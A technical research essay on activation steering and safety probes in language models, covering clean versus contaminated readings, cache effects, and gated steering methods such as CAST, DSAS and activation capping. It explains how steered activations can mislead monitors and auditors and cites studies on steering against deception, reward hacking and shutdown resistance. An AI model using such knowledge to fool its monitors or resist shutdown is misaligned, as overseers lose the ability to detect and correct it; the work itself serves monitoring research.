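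Fan and colleagues say the drop occurs because a single activation mixes the effect of steering with the particular concept. The shift formula suggests one way this could happen. A new concept brings a new vector v, and so a value of w·v that was not in the probe's training data. However, the new concept also changes what counts as success, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the vector. Still, the experiment suggests that an operator who trains a safety probe on steered activations should retest it whenever the steering vector changes.

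No published experiment appears to have measured the same safety detector's score immediately before and after steering in one forward pass. The closest test is in *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions. The test steered Qwen3-32B back towards its usual assistant persona at layer 32, then logged the reading along the steering direction. The reading without steering came from a separate run.

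As the steering strength α rose from 0 to 1.5, the late reading moved smoothly back towards the normal persona. But the persona quality of the model's answers, rated from 0 to 3 by another model, fell by 0.24. The reading's recovery was expected because the test set the steering vector's length to the gap between the drifted and normal readings. By the shift formula, steering at α = 1 adds exactly that gap to the reading, whatever happens to the answers.

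For a linear probe at the steering layer, a before-and-after experiment would mostly confirm the same arithmetic. Nobody seems to have measured how many alarms a working safety probe loses or gains at each steering strength. This depends on how many real requests score close to the threshold, which can't be calculated from the formula.

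## What reading first guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

If an operator steers the output of a single layer, every reading taken at or below that layer, before the change is applied, equals the reading an unsteered model would give on the same text. This is true at every token, even if the operator has steered all the earlier ones. Steering does affect later layers, and those effects are hard to subtract.

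### Why the early reading depends only on the text

L is the steering layer, and h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, with h(0, t) as the embedding. Layer ℓ computes h(ℓ, t) from h(ℓ−1, t) and its keys and values for tokens 1 to t, all of which come from the outputs of layer ℓ−1. Steering replaces h(L, t) with a changed vector and passes that vector to layer L+1.

Now compare the steered run with an unsteered run on exactly the same text, starting at the bottom.

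1. The embeddings depend only on the tokens and their positions, so they are the same in both runs.
2. Layer 1 takes its inputs, keys and values from the embeddings. Its outputs are therefore the same in both runs, at every token.
3. Layer 2 takes everything from the outputs of layer 1, so its outputs are the same too. The argument repeats for each layer up to L, which takes everything from layer L−1.
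4. Steering changes the output of layer L only after layer L has computed it. Layer L+1 receives the changed vector and stores keys and values that reflect it, but no layer at or below L ever uses the cache entries of layer L+1.

A probe that reads at or below layer L, before the change in step 4, therefore gives the same score, s₀(x), as it would on the unsteered model given the text so far, so the first bracket in the earlier decomposition, s − s₀(x), is zero.

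The proof doesn't depend on what the operator does to the output of layer L. The operator can add a vector, project out a direction or apply a cap, and can vary the strength from token to token or let a gate choose it. If the gate uses only early readings, its decisions also depend only on the text, so an auditor who has the model and a transcript can work out when the gate steered. The operator can also test the code by replaying the finished text and checking that the scores match those logged during generation. A clear mismatch means that a hook is in the wrong place or one of the assumptions below is false.

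### What the proof assumes

Both runs must use the same weights. If the operator updates the model mid-conversation and keeps the cache, the old entries come from a different model.

The proof needs causal attention, in which no token attends to a later one, so that new tokens don't change what the lower layers compute for earlier tokens. Without it, a score from token 5 would be out of date at token 6, and the cache would be wrong even without steering. Even then, steering couldn't reach the lower layers, because each layer would still take its inputs from the one below.

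The guarantee holds only if the chosen token is the only thing that carries over from above the steering layer in one forward pass to below it in the next. A model that fed its last layer's vector back in as the next input would break this condition. A memory that belongs to one layer and depends only on that layer's inputs is allowed, because it behaves like the cache in the proof.

The equality also holds only up to rounding. Computers round every sum, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Generation handles one token at a time while a replay handles many at once, so the two scores may differ in their last digits. This can change a gate's decision only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

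The last assumption, that there is only one steering layer, is false for many published methods, as the exceptions below will show.

### Four layers and three tokens

A grid of layers and tokens shows how far the effect of steering spreads. Suppose the network has four layers, the text has three tokens, and the operator steers the output of layer 2 at every token. A cell is clean if it must equal what the unsteered model computes on the same text, and touched if steering could have changed it.

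| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | touched | touched | touched |
| Layer 3 | touched | touched | touched |
| Layer 2, after the change | touched | touched | touched |
| Layer 2, before the change | clean | clean | clean |
| Layer 1 | clean | clean | clean |
| Embedding | clean | clean | clean |

Belitsky and colleagues describe steering as spreading "vertically" to later layers and "horizontally" to future tokens. In the grid, the effect moves up and to the right but never down. When layer 1 at token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2, it reads only what layer 1 stored for them.

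Now suppose the operator switches the steering off at token 3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (steering off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | touched | touched | touched through the cache and layer 3 |
| Layer 3 | touched | touched | touched through the cache |
| Layer 2, as passed to layer 3 | touched | touched | clean |
| Layer 1 | clean | clean | clean |

At token 3, layer 3 receives a clean vector from layer 2. It then attends to tokens 1 and 2, whose keys and values at layer 3 come from steered vectors, so the earlier steering affects its output. Layer 4 receives that output and also attends to its own altered cache entries for tokens 1 and 2. A probe at layer 3 or 4 therefore stays contaminated after the steering stops, for as long as the steered tokens' entries remain in the cache.

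Suppose attention in layer 3 at token 3 gives weights of 0.3 to token 1, 0.3 to token 2 and 0.4 to token 3 itself. If steering has raised the stored values of the first two tokens by 2 in some direction, the attention output at token 3 rises by (0.3 + 0.3) × 2 = 1.2 in that direction, even though the operator added nothing at token 3.

The example keeps the attention weights fixed, which is a fair simplification at least for refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tested this by running the model without steering at each step, storing its attention weights, and forcing a steered pass on the same input to use them. The weights mattered very little. Steering worked mainly through the values, and much of its effect on the values came directly from the added vector.

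### How much the cache carries

The grid shows where steering can have an effect but not how large the effect is. Two experiments that held the text fixed found effects of very different sizes, probably because one steered far more of the text than the other.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector at layer 20 of 28, but only at paragraph breaks. The vector had the same norm as the activation it changed. He then ran 789 finished answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, through the model twice, once with the steering in its original places and once without. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after a steered break, the two runs gave probabilities that differed by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the two runs' probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1%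 of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

These figures are reassuring about sparse steering, but they aren't probe scores. Many tokens are nearly certain whatever is in the model's cache, so their ratio would be near one. A probe might also read a direction that has little effect on the next token.

Bajwa and Poesio steered much more of the text. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a transcript, asked whether it displayed a behaviour, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They steered every token of the transcript at five neighbouring layers but not the question, so they never added a vector at the position that produced the answer. Steering low-stakes conversations with the mass-mean direction for high stakes at α = 1 moved the answer 72% of the way from its low-stakes average to its high-stakes average. The effect could reach the answer only through attention to the steered positions.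 An operator who steers every token can therefore expect the cache to matter for any probe above the steering layer, even after the steering stops.

In a long conversation, both the cache and the text can carry the effects of steering into later turns, which makes the results harder to interpret. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns and kept the steered cache throughout. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model began to repeat itself in loops. Altered cache entries may have caused this, but the repetitive text also stayed in the context, where it may well have led to more repetition. Part of the fall may also come from the length of the conversation, since the share fell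 from 91% to 71% when a system prompt asked for the concept without any steering. Replaying the same conversations without steering would separate the effect of the altered cache from the effect of the text.

### Where the guarantee fails

When several layers are steered, the only clean readings are those taken before the change at the lowest steered layer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding a separate vector at each of layers 15 to 20. Even if a hook at layer 18 correctly reads the activation before that layer's vector is added, the reading is contaminated by the vectors from layers 15, 16 and 17 and their effects on later computation. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), every gate after the first likewise reads activations that earlier layers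 have already steered.

Steering at the embeddings leaves almost nothing clean to read. The lowest steering layer is then layer 0, so the only clean vector is the current token's embedding before steering changes it. That vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the output of a probe on it could depend only on which token it is.

Methods that edit the cache directly need a separate rule, because they can change a layer's keys and values without changing the layer below. If the lowest edited layer is layer m, clean readings end at the output of layer m−1. The method of Belitsky and colleagues edits every layer, so the reply has no clean readings above the embeddings. Steering may not require editing every layer. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that when two models were steered through cached values alone, editing the layers between 33% and 66% of the depth worked as well as editing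 all of them. In a 32-layer model, that would leave roughly the first ten layers clean.

Some probes work only above the steering layer. Their readings are late readings, and the proof says nothing about them.

The last exception arises when the cache persists after the steering settings change. Suppose the operator steers at layer 10 in the first turn of a conversation, then in the second turn moves the steering to layer 16 and reads at layer 12. The read comes before the steering in the current pass, but the cache for layers 11 and 12 still holds entries from the first turn that reflect the steering at layer 10. So L in the proof has to be the lowest layer steered since the oldest entry in the cache was computed.

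Whether a later turn reuses those entries can depend on how the provider runs its servers. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes systems in which one group of machines processes prompts and another generates tokens. Each new turn goes to a prompt machine, which recomputes the cache for the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies. Because this takes a lot of computation, other systems store the old cache or send the new turn to the machine that already holds it. Recomputing with steering off makes the old entries clean at every layer, while reusing the cache keeps whatever steering put there. A late probe could therefore score two copies of the same conversation differently, depending on which machine was free.

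Reusing a cache can carry steering from one conversation to another. Belitsky and colleagues point out that software can compute the cache for a system prompt once and use it for many users. If steering was on during that computation, conversations that were never steered would start with cache entries affected by it above the steering layer.

### How the text carries steering back

Even where the guarantee fully holds, steering can influence an early reading through the model's output, because each generated token is fed into the bottom of the network on the next forward pass.

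If a steered and an unsteered run use the same random numbers to pick tokens, their early readings are identical for as long as they pick the same tokens, however strongly the operator steers. The vector may be changing token probabilities at every step without changing the activations at layer 12. Once steering changes a token, the two texts differ, and the early reading no longer meets the own-text standard, although it may sometimes match the own-text score by coincidence.

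The proof implies that any difference between an early reading and the own-text score comes from the words. With a late reading, the difference could also come from the vector or the cache.

Suppose the refusal chatbot's gate adds the refusal vector when the layer-12 score at the end of a request is above 1.5 (the scores here are invented). A user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The score is 2.4, so the gate adds the vector. The model replies that it can't help anyone get into a home that isn't theirs, and suggests a locksmith for people who are locked out. The user then writes, "Fair enough. How do those locks work, though?" The score is now 0.9, so the gate doesn't add the vector.

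Without steering, the model would have explained how to open the door, and the same follow-up question would have come after a list of instructions. If the score would then have been 2.1, steering lowered the reading by 1.2, entirely through the words of the refusal.

The score of 0.9 is a correct measurement because the unsteered model would give the same score if it read this conversation from the beginning. It is also a reasonable basis for the gate's decision, which needs only the same-text standard. The conversation now contains a refusal, and a model that has just read its own refusal may well answer the follow-up cautiously. The restarts in the experiment with prefilled replies showed that the unsteered model can respond to text written under steering.

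The same score is misleading if the operator takes it as a measure of what the user wants. The user may still want to get through the neighbour's door, and the first request is still in the context. The score fell because the chatbot wrote a refusal. Moving the probe to another layer wouldn't help, because every accurate reading of the current text reflects that refusal. The operator would do better to store the 2.4 and have the gate use the highest score of the conversation so far. The drawback is that a user who asked one bad question would get cautious answers for much longer.

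It is also possible that the probe has learned to recognise apologies, in which case 0.9 is an uncontaminated reading from an invalid probe. To check, the operator could paste the same refusal into an unsteered conversation and follow it with a plainly harmful request. If the score stays low, the probe is reacting to the refusal and would make the same mistake after refusals the model produced without steering.

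The early score for the follow-up is 0.9 whether the servers reused or recomputed the cache, but the second reply may differ. If they reused it, layers above 16 still attend to entries from the steered refusal, which may push the model towards refusing again. If they recomputed it, only the words of the refusal remain. The gate therefore can't detect whether the model is still partly steered.

Within a single reply, a designer can keep the text from switching the steering off. Once the condition for steering is met, Lee and colleagues' method applies the vector in every subsequent forward pass, so a later fall in the score has no effect on the steering.

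Steered text also affects a gate because the probe never saw such text in training. Vitenko tried to leave useful checks in the model's reasoning unsteered. He trained a probe on 1,000 unsteered solutions to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. During steered generation, whenever the probe predicted such a check, the gate skipped steering at that break and the next three. The gate didn't preserve more accuracy than skipping the same share of breaks at random (the estimate was 1 percentage point lower, within the margin of error), and it saved 20% of tokens, compared with 30% for random skipping.

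The probe and the steering both used layer 20, and the gate had to read each activation to determine whether to steer it. The proof shows that neither the vector nor the cache can have distorted the probe's scores. This leaves two likely explanations. The steered solutions contained far fewer expressions of doubt than the training solutions, so the probe was reading unfamiliar text. The probe may also have been too weak from the start. Only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt in the unsteered solutions corrected an answer, and when the target is that rare, most alarms from a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 are likely to be false. Testing the probe on finished steered solutions, with the steering off, would help show which explanation is right.

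### What an early layer may not yet know

An early reading is useful only if the model has already computed the property by that layer. This is a problem when the best layer for detection is above the steering layer, because steering can alter readings there.

Bajwa and Poesio found this conflict for all three behaviours they studied in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They selected one layer for detection and five neighbouring layers for steering. The last column of the table follows from the proof.

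| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering | Highest layer with a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | 11 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | 6 |

For deception, the conflict barely matters on Bajwa and Poesio's training data. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so moving the probe from layer 12 to layer 11 would hardly change it. For the other two behaviours, the probe would have to move down by 14 and 13 layers. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.940 in cross-validation, which tests on each part of the training data in turn after holding it out of training. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes on new kinds of data only at the best layers, so it is unknown how well a layer-6 probe would do there.

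They suggest that the more complex a behaviour is, the later a probe can detect it. Their deception examples differed only in the persona set by the system prompt. Detecting high stakes requires understanding a whole situation, and the probe read a median of 58 tokens, compared with six for deception. Detecting sycophancy requires combining the reply's content with whether the user's claim was true. If this explanation is right, early readings will work best for simple properties and worst for those that depend on relating several parts of the text.

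The table may make the conflict look worse than it is for an operator who wants to change behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by how far they moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, rather than by their effect on what the model then wrote. The two measures often disagreed. On real conversations, the high-stakes direction at α = 2 moved the judgement by more than the full gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but another model's rating of how seriously the model's own replies treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. The best layers for changing replies may be higher up, which would leave more layers below them for a clean probe.

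Other researchers steer at higher layers. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 for their concepts in the same Llama model. Steering there would leave the layer-12 deception probe uncontaminated, but the probes for high stakes and sycophancy would still be four or five layers too high. Vitenko steered about 70% of the way through the network, or around layer 22 in a 32-layer model, which is above all three of the best detecting layers. But he was steering how much a model checks its own work, and steering that late may not work for refusal or sycophancy. For each behaviour, the operator has to measure how much detection worsens when the probe moves down and how much control weakens when the steering moves up.

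## How published systems order detection and steering

The refusal chatbot read activations at one layer and steered at one higher layer. Some published systems read once per reply, others read at every token, and many steer at several layers. As a result, some detectors never read activations changed by their own steering, while others read them constantly.

### CAST checks the prompt once

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the closest published system to the chatbot. It uses a condition vector c to recognise a type of request and a behaviour vector v to make the model refuse:

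h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so CAST adds the vector in full or not at all. At some layers, f is instead 1 when the similarity is below θ.

Simplifying the formula shows how this can happen. The projection is a multiple of c, on the same side as h, so its cosine similarity with h is |c·h| / (|c||h|). The score therefore measures how closely an activation lies along the line through c, whichever way it points. Harmful requests can score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, so their scores differ somewhat from this expression.)

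To find c for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a benign instruction. They averaged the activations over all of each prompt's tokens, centred the averages, and took the direction along which they varied most. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated the two groups.

CAST reads and changes activations at different layers and mostly in different forward passes, although the formula uses the same h for both. In the 32-layer model Hermes 2 Pro, it reads layer 7 and steers layers 15 and 17 to 24. It reads only in the first full pass, which processes the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the behaviour vector in every later pass. The paper's appendix restricts the check to the first pass, as does the code in IBM's *CAST*, which documents a later toolkit version of the method. However, one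 passage in the paper suggests that generated text can also trigger a condition.

Lee and colleagues list the layers for 22 combinations of model and condition. In 21 of them, the condition layer is below every steered layer, so the proof about the lowest steered layer is enough to show that the reading is clean. This order may be unintentional. They searched for conditions mainly in the first half of each network because that had worked in their experience, and they steered mostly in the second half.

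The exception is hate speech in the small Qwen 1.5 model, where CAST reads layer 11 and steers layers 10 to 20. In IBM's code, steering layer 10 wouldn't contaminate the reading at layer 11. On the first pass, the code adds nothing at layer 10 because it has not yet detected the condition. At layer 11 it takes the reading before adding the vector, and once the condition holds it stops checking. It starts steering layer 10 on the second pass, when it no longer takes readings. Within one reply, the detector in this code can't read an activation that the steering has changed, whatever layers the user picks. The paper's experiments used an earlier library, which may have handled this case differently.

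By default, the same code steers the prompt pass from the point where the condition is met up through the later layers. An operator who wants an uncontaminated reading of the prompt from a late layer has to switch this off.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build the condition. For Hermes 2 Pro, they report these refusal rates:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
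|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.33% | 1.00% |
| Refusal vector always on | 98.00% | 91.80% |
| Refusal vector with the condition | 83.33% | 2.40% |

Without the condition, the model refuses nine in ten ordinary requests. The other six models show much the same pattern, refusing between 1.8% and 6.8% of harmless requests with the condition in place. The absolute refusal rates for harmful requests may be too high, though. The test counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any word from a list that included "harm", "violence" and "illegal", and a model that complies with a request about violence may well use those words.

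The condition also lets through some harmful requests that the vector would have stopped. The model refused 441 of 450 requests with always-on steering and 375 with conditional steering. If both runs steer in the same way and pick tokens without randomness, the condition missed at least 66 requests that always-on steering refused. These are ordinary detection errors and not the result of contamination, because CAST took each reading before it had steered anything.

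CAST checks only once per reply, so it can't react to later changes, such as a story that begins innocently and turns into a set of harmful instructions. After a false alarm, steering stays on until the end of the reply. In a chat, the next message normally starts a new generation and therefore a new check. An agent that reads a malicious email halfway through its work gets a new check only if its software starts a new generation after each tool call.

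Even a new check may miss a change of subject. IBM's version averages the activations over every token in the first pass unless it is set to read only the last token. Suppose a user adds a harmful 100-token request to a conversation containing 1,900 tokens of harmless text. If the software processes the whole conversation again, the request makes up 5% of the average, so the reading mostly reflects the earlier text even though steering has not contaminated it.

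### DSAS checks every token at every steered layer

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues designed Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) to repeat the decision at each token and each steered layer. Every steered layer has a gate with a value g between 0 and 1, which mixes the original activation with a steered version T(h):

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

T can be any steering method. If it adds αv, the formula reduces to h + gαv, so g scales the steering strength. The gate is a linear probe whose score passes through the logistic function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 2 into 0.88.

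To train the gates, the researchers run the unsteered model on texts that show the unwanted behaviour and on neutral texts, average the activations over each text, and fit a logistic regression at each layer. They use averages because the individual tokens are unlabelled and a harmful text can start with harmless words. When the system runs, each gate reads single tokens, before the steering at its own layer but after the steering at all lower layers. Its training data included no activations affected by steering at lower layers.

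Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge this last mismatch. They reply that an activation that lower layers have already pushed away from the unwanted behaviour should get a lower score, and therefore weaker steering, and that it does. They add that they measured all their results with the gates running on steered activations.

An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose a model is steered at two layers, a toxic token would score 2 at both without steering, and full-strength steering lowers a score by 3. The first gate opens to 0.88, so the steering lowers the score by 2.64. The second gate's reading depends on whether the layers in between pass on the whole change or partly undo it. The table compares a second gate that uses its live reading with a hypothetical one that uses the unsteered score of 2.

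| | Whole change reaches the second gate | Layers in between undo half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Live reading at the second gate | −0.64 | 0.68 |
| Final score if the gate uses the live reading | −1.68 | −1.31 |
| Final score if the gate uses the unsteered score | −3.28 | −1.96 |

With live readings, the final score hardly depends on what happened between the layers. If the second gate uses the unsteered score instead, it steers at 0.88 in both cases and pushes the token much further than necessary in the first. Too much steering can damage fluency, so the contaminated reading is better for steering in this example.

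The reply fails if steering can lower the score without reducing the behaviour. Suppose the model writes toxic text because of a different component of the activation, one that co-occurred with the gate's direction in the training texts. Steering at the first layer still lowers the second gate's reading to −0.64, even if it barely affects that component. The second gate then steers at 34% of full strength, when it should have steered at no less than the 88% it would have applied without the first intervention.

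The gate values are also unreliable as a record. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues present them as a way to pinpoint which tokens need steering and by how much. This is reasonable at the lowest steered layer, where no steering at a lower layer has altered the activations. Higher gates measure only what is left after the lower ones have acted. In the example, an auditor who looked only at the second gate would see a score of −0.64 and classify a toxic token as harmless.

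In a second version of DSAS, the researchers train the gates and the steering together. They run the unwanted texts through the steered layers during training, so the higher gates learn from activations already changed by steering in lower layers. This removes the mismatch, but if training only rewards moving unwanted texts towards wanted ones, the gates all open almost fully because opening them carries no penalty. The researchers therefore add a penalty for changing the activations of neutral texts.

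The DSAS paper reports that DSAS reduces toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities than three other conditional methods, CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer. Because the tests used the complete system, they are good evidence that it works despite its contaminated readings. They are weaker evidence for the explanation that lower scores rightly lead to weaker steering. Testing that explanation would require giving the higher gates the scores from an unsteered run on the same text and seeing whether the results get worse.

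### GAPS chooses which neurons to steer

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep a gate for each token and add a decision for each neuron, by which they mean a single number in the activation vector. Their update is

h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The masks m₁ and m₂ consist of zeros and ones, and a neuron changes only if both masks contain a one for it.

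The researchers fix the mask m₁ in advance. It keeps only the neurons whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted examples, which with 700 examples of each means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The other mask depends on each neuron's current value. For each neuron, the researchers fit one bell curve to its values in the wanted examples and another to its values in the unwanted ones. The system steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve.

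Suppose a neuron averages 2 in the unwanted examples and 0 in the wanted ones, with the same spread in both. The boundary is then at 1, so the system leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged but steers a value of 1.5. With α = 1 and the gate fully open, it moves 1.5 to −0.5.

In their main experiments, Fereidouni and colleagues steered only layer 15. The gates read that layer's activations before the steering is applied, so steering can influence them only through the words of the reply.

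A reading taken after steering is harder to correct than it would be with a fixed vector, because the shift in a linear probe's score is no longer constant. The shift is the sum of α·g·wᵢvᵢ over the steered neurons, and the set of steered neurons varies from token to token. To undo it, an operator would have to log g and the whole mask for each token, whereas logging the pre-steering score would be much easier.

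The researchers tested GAPS on top of CAST and DSAS, and tuned each method under a limit on how much general ability the model could lose. Without steering, 6.52% of the continuations from Gemma-3 4B were toxic. DSAS alone lowered the rate to 3.52%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48%. CAST alone lowered the rate to 3.70%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 2.14%.

These experiments also provide an outside comparison of the two older methods. DSAS did slightly better than CAST on Gemma but worse on Qwen-3 1.7B, where it left 4.06% toxic continuations against CAST's 3.56%. Neither method ran in quite its original form. Fereidouni and colleagues describe CAST as testing the current activation at every generation step, whereas Lee and colleagues test only the prompt. DSAS steered only one layer, so none of its gates read activations already changed by steering at an earlier layer, and the comparison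 can't settle whether contaminated gates are a problem.

Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the live mask, and their figures for CAST mostly support this. On Qwen, toxicity fell to 2.16% with the live mask alone and to 3.20% with the fixed mask alone. On Gemma, the fixed mask reduced toxicity more, to 2.78%, compared with 3.06% for the live mask.

### Activation capping reads and changes the same direction

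Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, uses a single direction as both sensor and steering vector, so it has no separate detector. To find this direction, the researchers asked three open models to play 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for the characters it fully acted out from the average for its ordinary assistant behaviour.

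A high reading along this axis means the model is behaving like its usual assistant self. Coding and how-to questions kept the reading high, but it fell in conversations where users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.

Capping keeps the reading within a normal range. Drift lowers the reading, so the lower limit is the one that matters. When the reading drops below it, capping adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up. The researchers report that capping made harmful or bizarre replies less common without reducing the models' abilities. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant persona and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, but capping made this behavior less severe.

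Suppose the floor is 3 and the readings over five turns of a conversation would be 5, 4, 2, 1 and −1 without capping. If capping had no effect on the words, a monitor just before the cap would show the same numbers, and a monitor just after it would show 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Any floor loses information in this way, because slight and serious drifts below it produce the same reading after the cap.

But capping changes what the model writes. Its reply at the third turn is probably more ordinary than it would have been without the cap, so the reading before the cap at the fourth turn might be 2.5 instead of 1. That reading is correct for the text that now exists, so the cap has to add only 0.5. However, the reading doesn't measure how far the uncapped conversation would have drifted.

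If an operator caps several layers, the first cap pushes the activation towards the assistant persona before it reaches the second capped layer, so the second cap may have little or nothing to add. An auditor who logged only the highest capped layer could find that its cap almost never acted and wrongly conclude that the conversation had never drifted.

Capping has an advantage over DSAS for monitoring because it changes nothing as long as every reading stays within the normal range. All layers, including late ones, then give the same readings as an unsteered run on the same text. The same is true of CAST when its condition isn't met. The logistic function in DSAS never reaches zero, so a harmless token with a score of −2 still gets 12% of the full steering, which slightly shifts every reading above the lowest steered layer.

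### PID Steering computes its feedback in advance

The system that uses the most feedback vocabulary appears to take no live readings at all. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies the idea of a PID controller, the kind that holds a car at a set speed. Such a controller corrects in proportion to the current error (P), to the sum of past errors (I), and to how fast the error is changing (D). PID Steering treats successive layers as successive moments in time. Written for separate layers, the standard PID rule is

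u(k) = K_P·e(k) + K_I·[e(1) + … + e(k)] + K_D·[e(k) − e(k−1)]

where u(k) is the correction at layer k and the three K values set the weight of each term. With only the P term, this is ordinary steering with a difference-in-means vector.

The researchers argue that the P term alone always leaves some error. They tested this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by tracking how much of the initial error remained at each layer. With P alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the I term removed the remaining error, but only after a large overshoot, and adding the D term made the overshoot much smaller.

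The paper defines e(k) as the average activation at layer k over a training set with the wanted behaviour, minus the average over a training set with the unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't include the current user's activations. The researchers compute the vectors layer by layer, steering the earlier layers and measuring the error that remains at the next one. This is feedback, but only from the training examples. By these equations, the corrections are fixed before the first user sends a message. The abstract calls the design "closed-loop", which describes how the vectors are computed better than how they act on a new request.

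The difference matters for unusual inputs. Suppose the wanted examples average 10 along some direction and the unwanted ones average 4. A P controller with K_P = 1 then adds 6 to every request, which moves a request at 9 to 15 and a request at 1 to 7. A controller with live readings and a target of 10 would add 1 to the first request and 9 to the second.

PID Steering has no detector at run time, so it has no monitoring signal of its own to contaminate, but it can contaminate the signal of a separate probe. The method computes a correction for every layer. If an operator applies them all, the probe has almost no unsteered activations to read above the first layer.

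### Feedback and measurement need different readings

The systems differ in whether their detectors read altered activations, steered text, both or neither.

| System | What it reads while running | What it changes | Does it read activations altered by its own steering? | Does it read text written under its own steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | The prompt, once per reply | Usually several higher layers | No | Only from earlier replies |
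| DSAS | Every token at every steered layer | The same activations | Yes, above the lowest steered layer | Yes |
| GAPS, as tested | The newest token at layer 15 | Selected neurons at layer 15 | No | Yes |
| Activation capping | The position along the axis | The same position | Only if several layers are capped | Yes |
| PID Steering | Nothing | Up to every layer | No | No |

The rule that a gate needs the score the unsteered model would give on the same text holds for a system with one steering layer, but the two-layer example shows that it doesn't hold for every gate in a larger system. When several gates act in one forward pass, a higher gate has to determine whether the model still needs steering after the lower gates have acted, and a clean reading can't show this. A clean reading is still the right record of what the model would have done with the text unaided. A system with several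 gates can therefore log the lowest gate's reading as the record and use live readings to control steering at the higher gates.

The better a feedback controller holds a probe score at its target, the less useful that score is for monitoring. If the controller always brings the score back to target, the score no longer measures how strongly the model was heading towards the unwanted behaviour. Similarly, when cruise control holds a car at exactly 100 km/h, the driver can detect a hill from the throttle but not from the speedometer. The amount of steering the controller applied is more informative than the score, so an operator should log it for each layer and token.

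Feedback also fails without warning if steering changes the probe's score more easily than it changes the behaviour, because the controller reduces its strength as soon as the score looks acceptable. A more robust controller would check its effect on something other than the probe. When Wilhelm and Kao (2026) evaluated agents they had steered away from reward hacking in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, they made this kind of check by counting the actions the agents took in their environment.

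*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) describes a controller that reads activations before steering them. The model is given a scenario about a shutdown and chooses between an answer that accepts it and one that keeps the process running. A classifier first reads layers 6, 10 and 18 of the unsteered model to detect whether the text is about a shutdown. If it is, and the unsteered model chooses the answer that keeps the process running, the controller steers layer 10, trying up to five strengths in increasing order. It keeps the first strength that changes the answer to accepting the shutdown while leaving enough probability on the two valid answers. If none succeeds, it returns the unsteered answer.

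This design gets both kinds of reading by using separate forward passes. The classifier reads activations before any steering, so it can use layer 18, well above the steering layer. The test of each strength measures the steering's effect on the model's answer, not on the classifier's score, so merely moving the activation along a probe's direction isn't enough to pass the test.

The benefit was very small. On the held-out data, the classifier recognised 75% of the 96 shutdown scenarios, but steering changed the answer in only two, and in each only when the two options appeared in one order. It changed no answers in the 96 scenarios that weren't about shutdowns, although the classifier wrongly flagged eight of them. Davaripour also notes that trying several strengths gives the method several chances to succeed, so a fair comparison would give another method the same number of attempts. The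 check takes little compute here because the answer is a single token. For a full reply, the system would have to generate and judge a complete text at each strength.

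## Why judging the steering needs more than the early reading

An operator of the refusal chatbot should judge the steering by its effect on the model's answers, as Davaripour's controller did. An early reading can show what the model was about to do, but not whether steering changed it. That effect can only be measured after steering, which can distort the measurement as well as the behaviour.

### The argument in steps

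1. The early reading of a given text has the same value at every steering strength, including zero, because the network computes it before the change.
2. A measurement that has the same value whether steering works, fails or backfires can't tell these cases apart.
3. Evidence about the effect must therefore come from something that happens after the change, such as a later activation, the probabilities for the next token, the text or an action.
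4. Such a measurement can register the effect only if steering can influence it. Steering may also influence it by a route that bypasses the behaviour.

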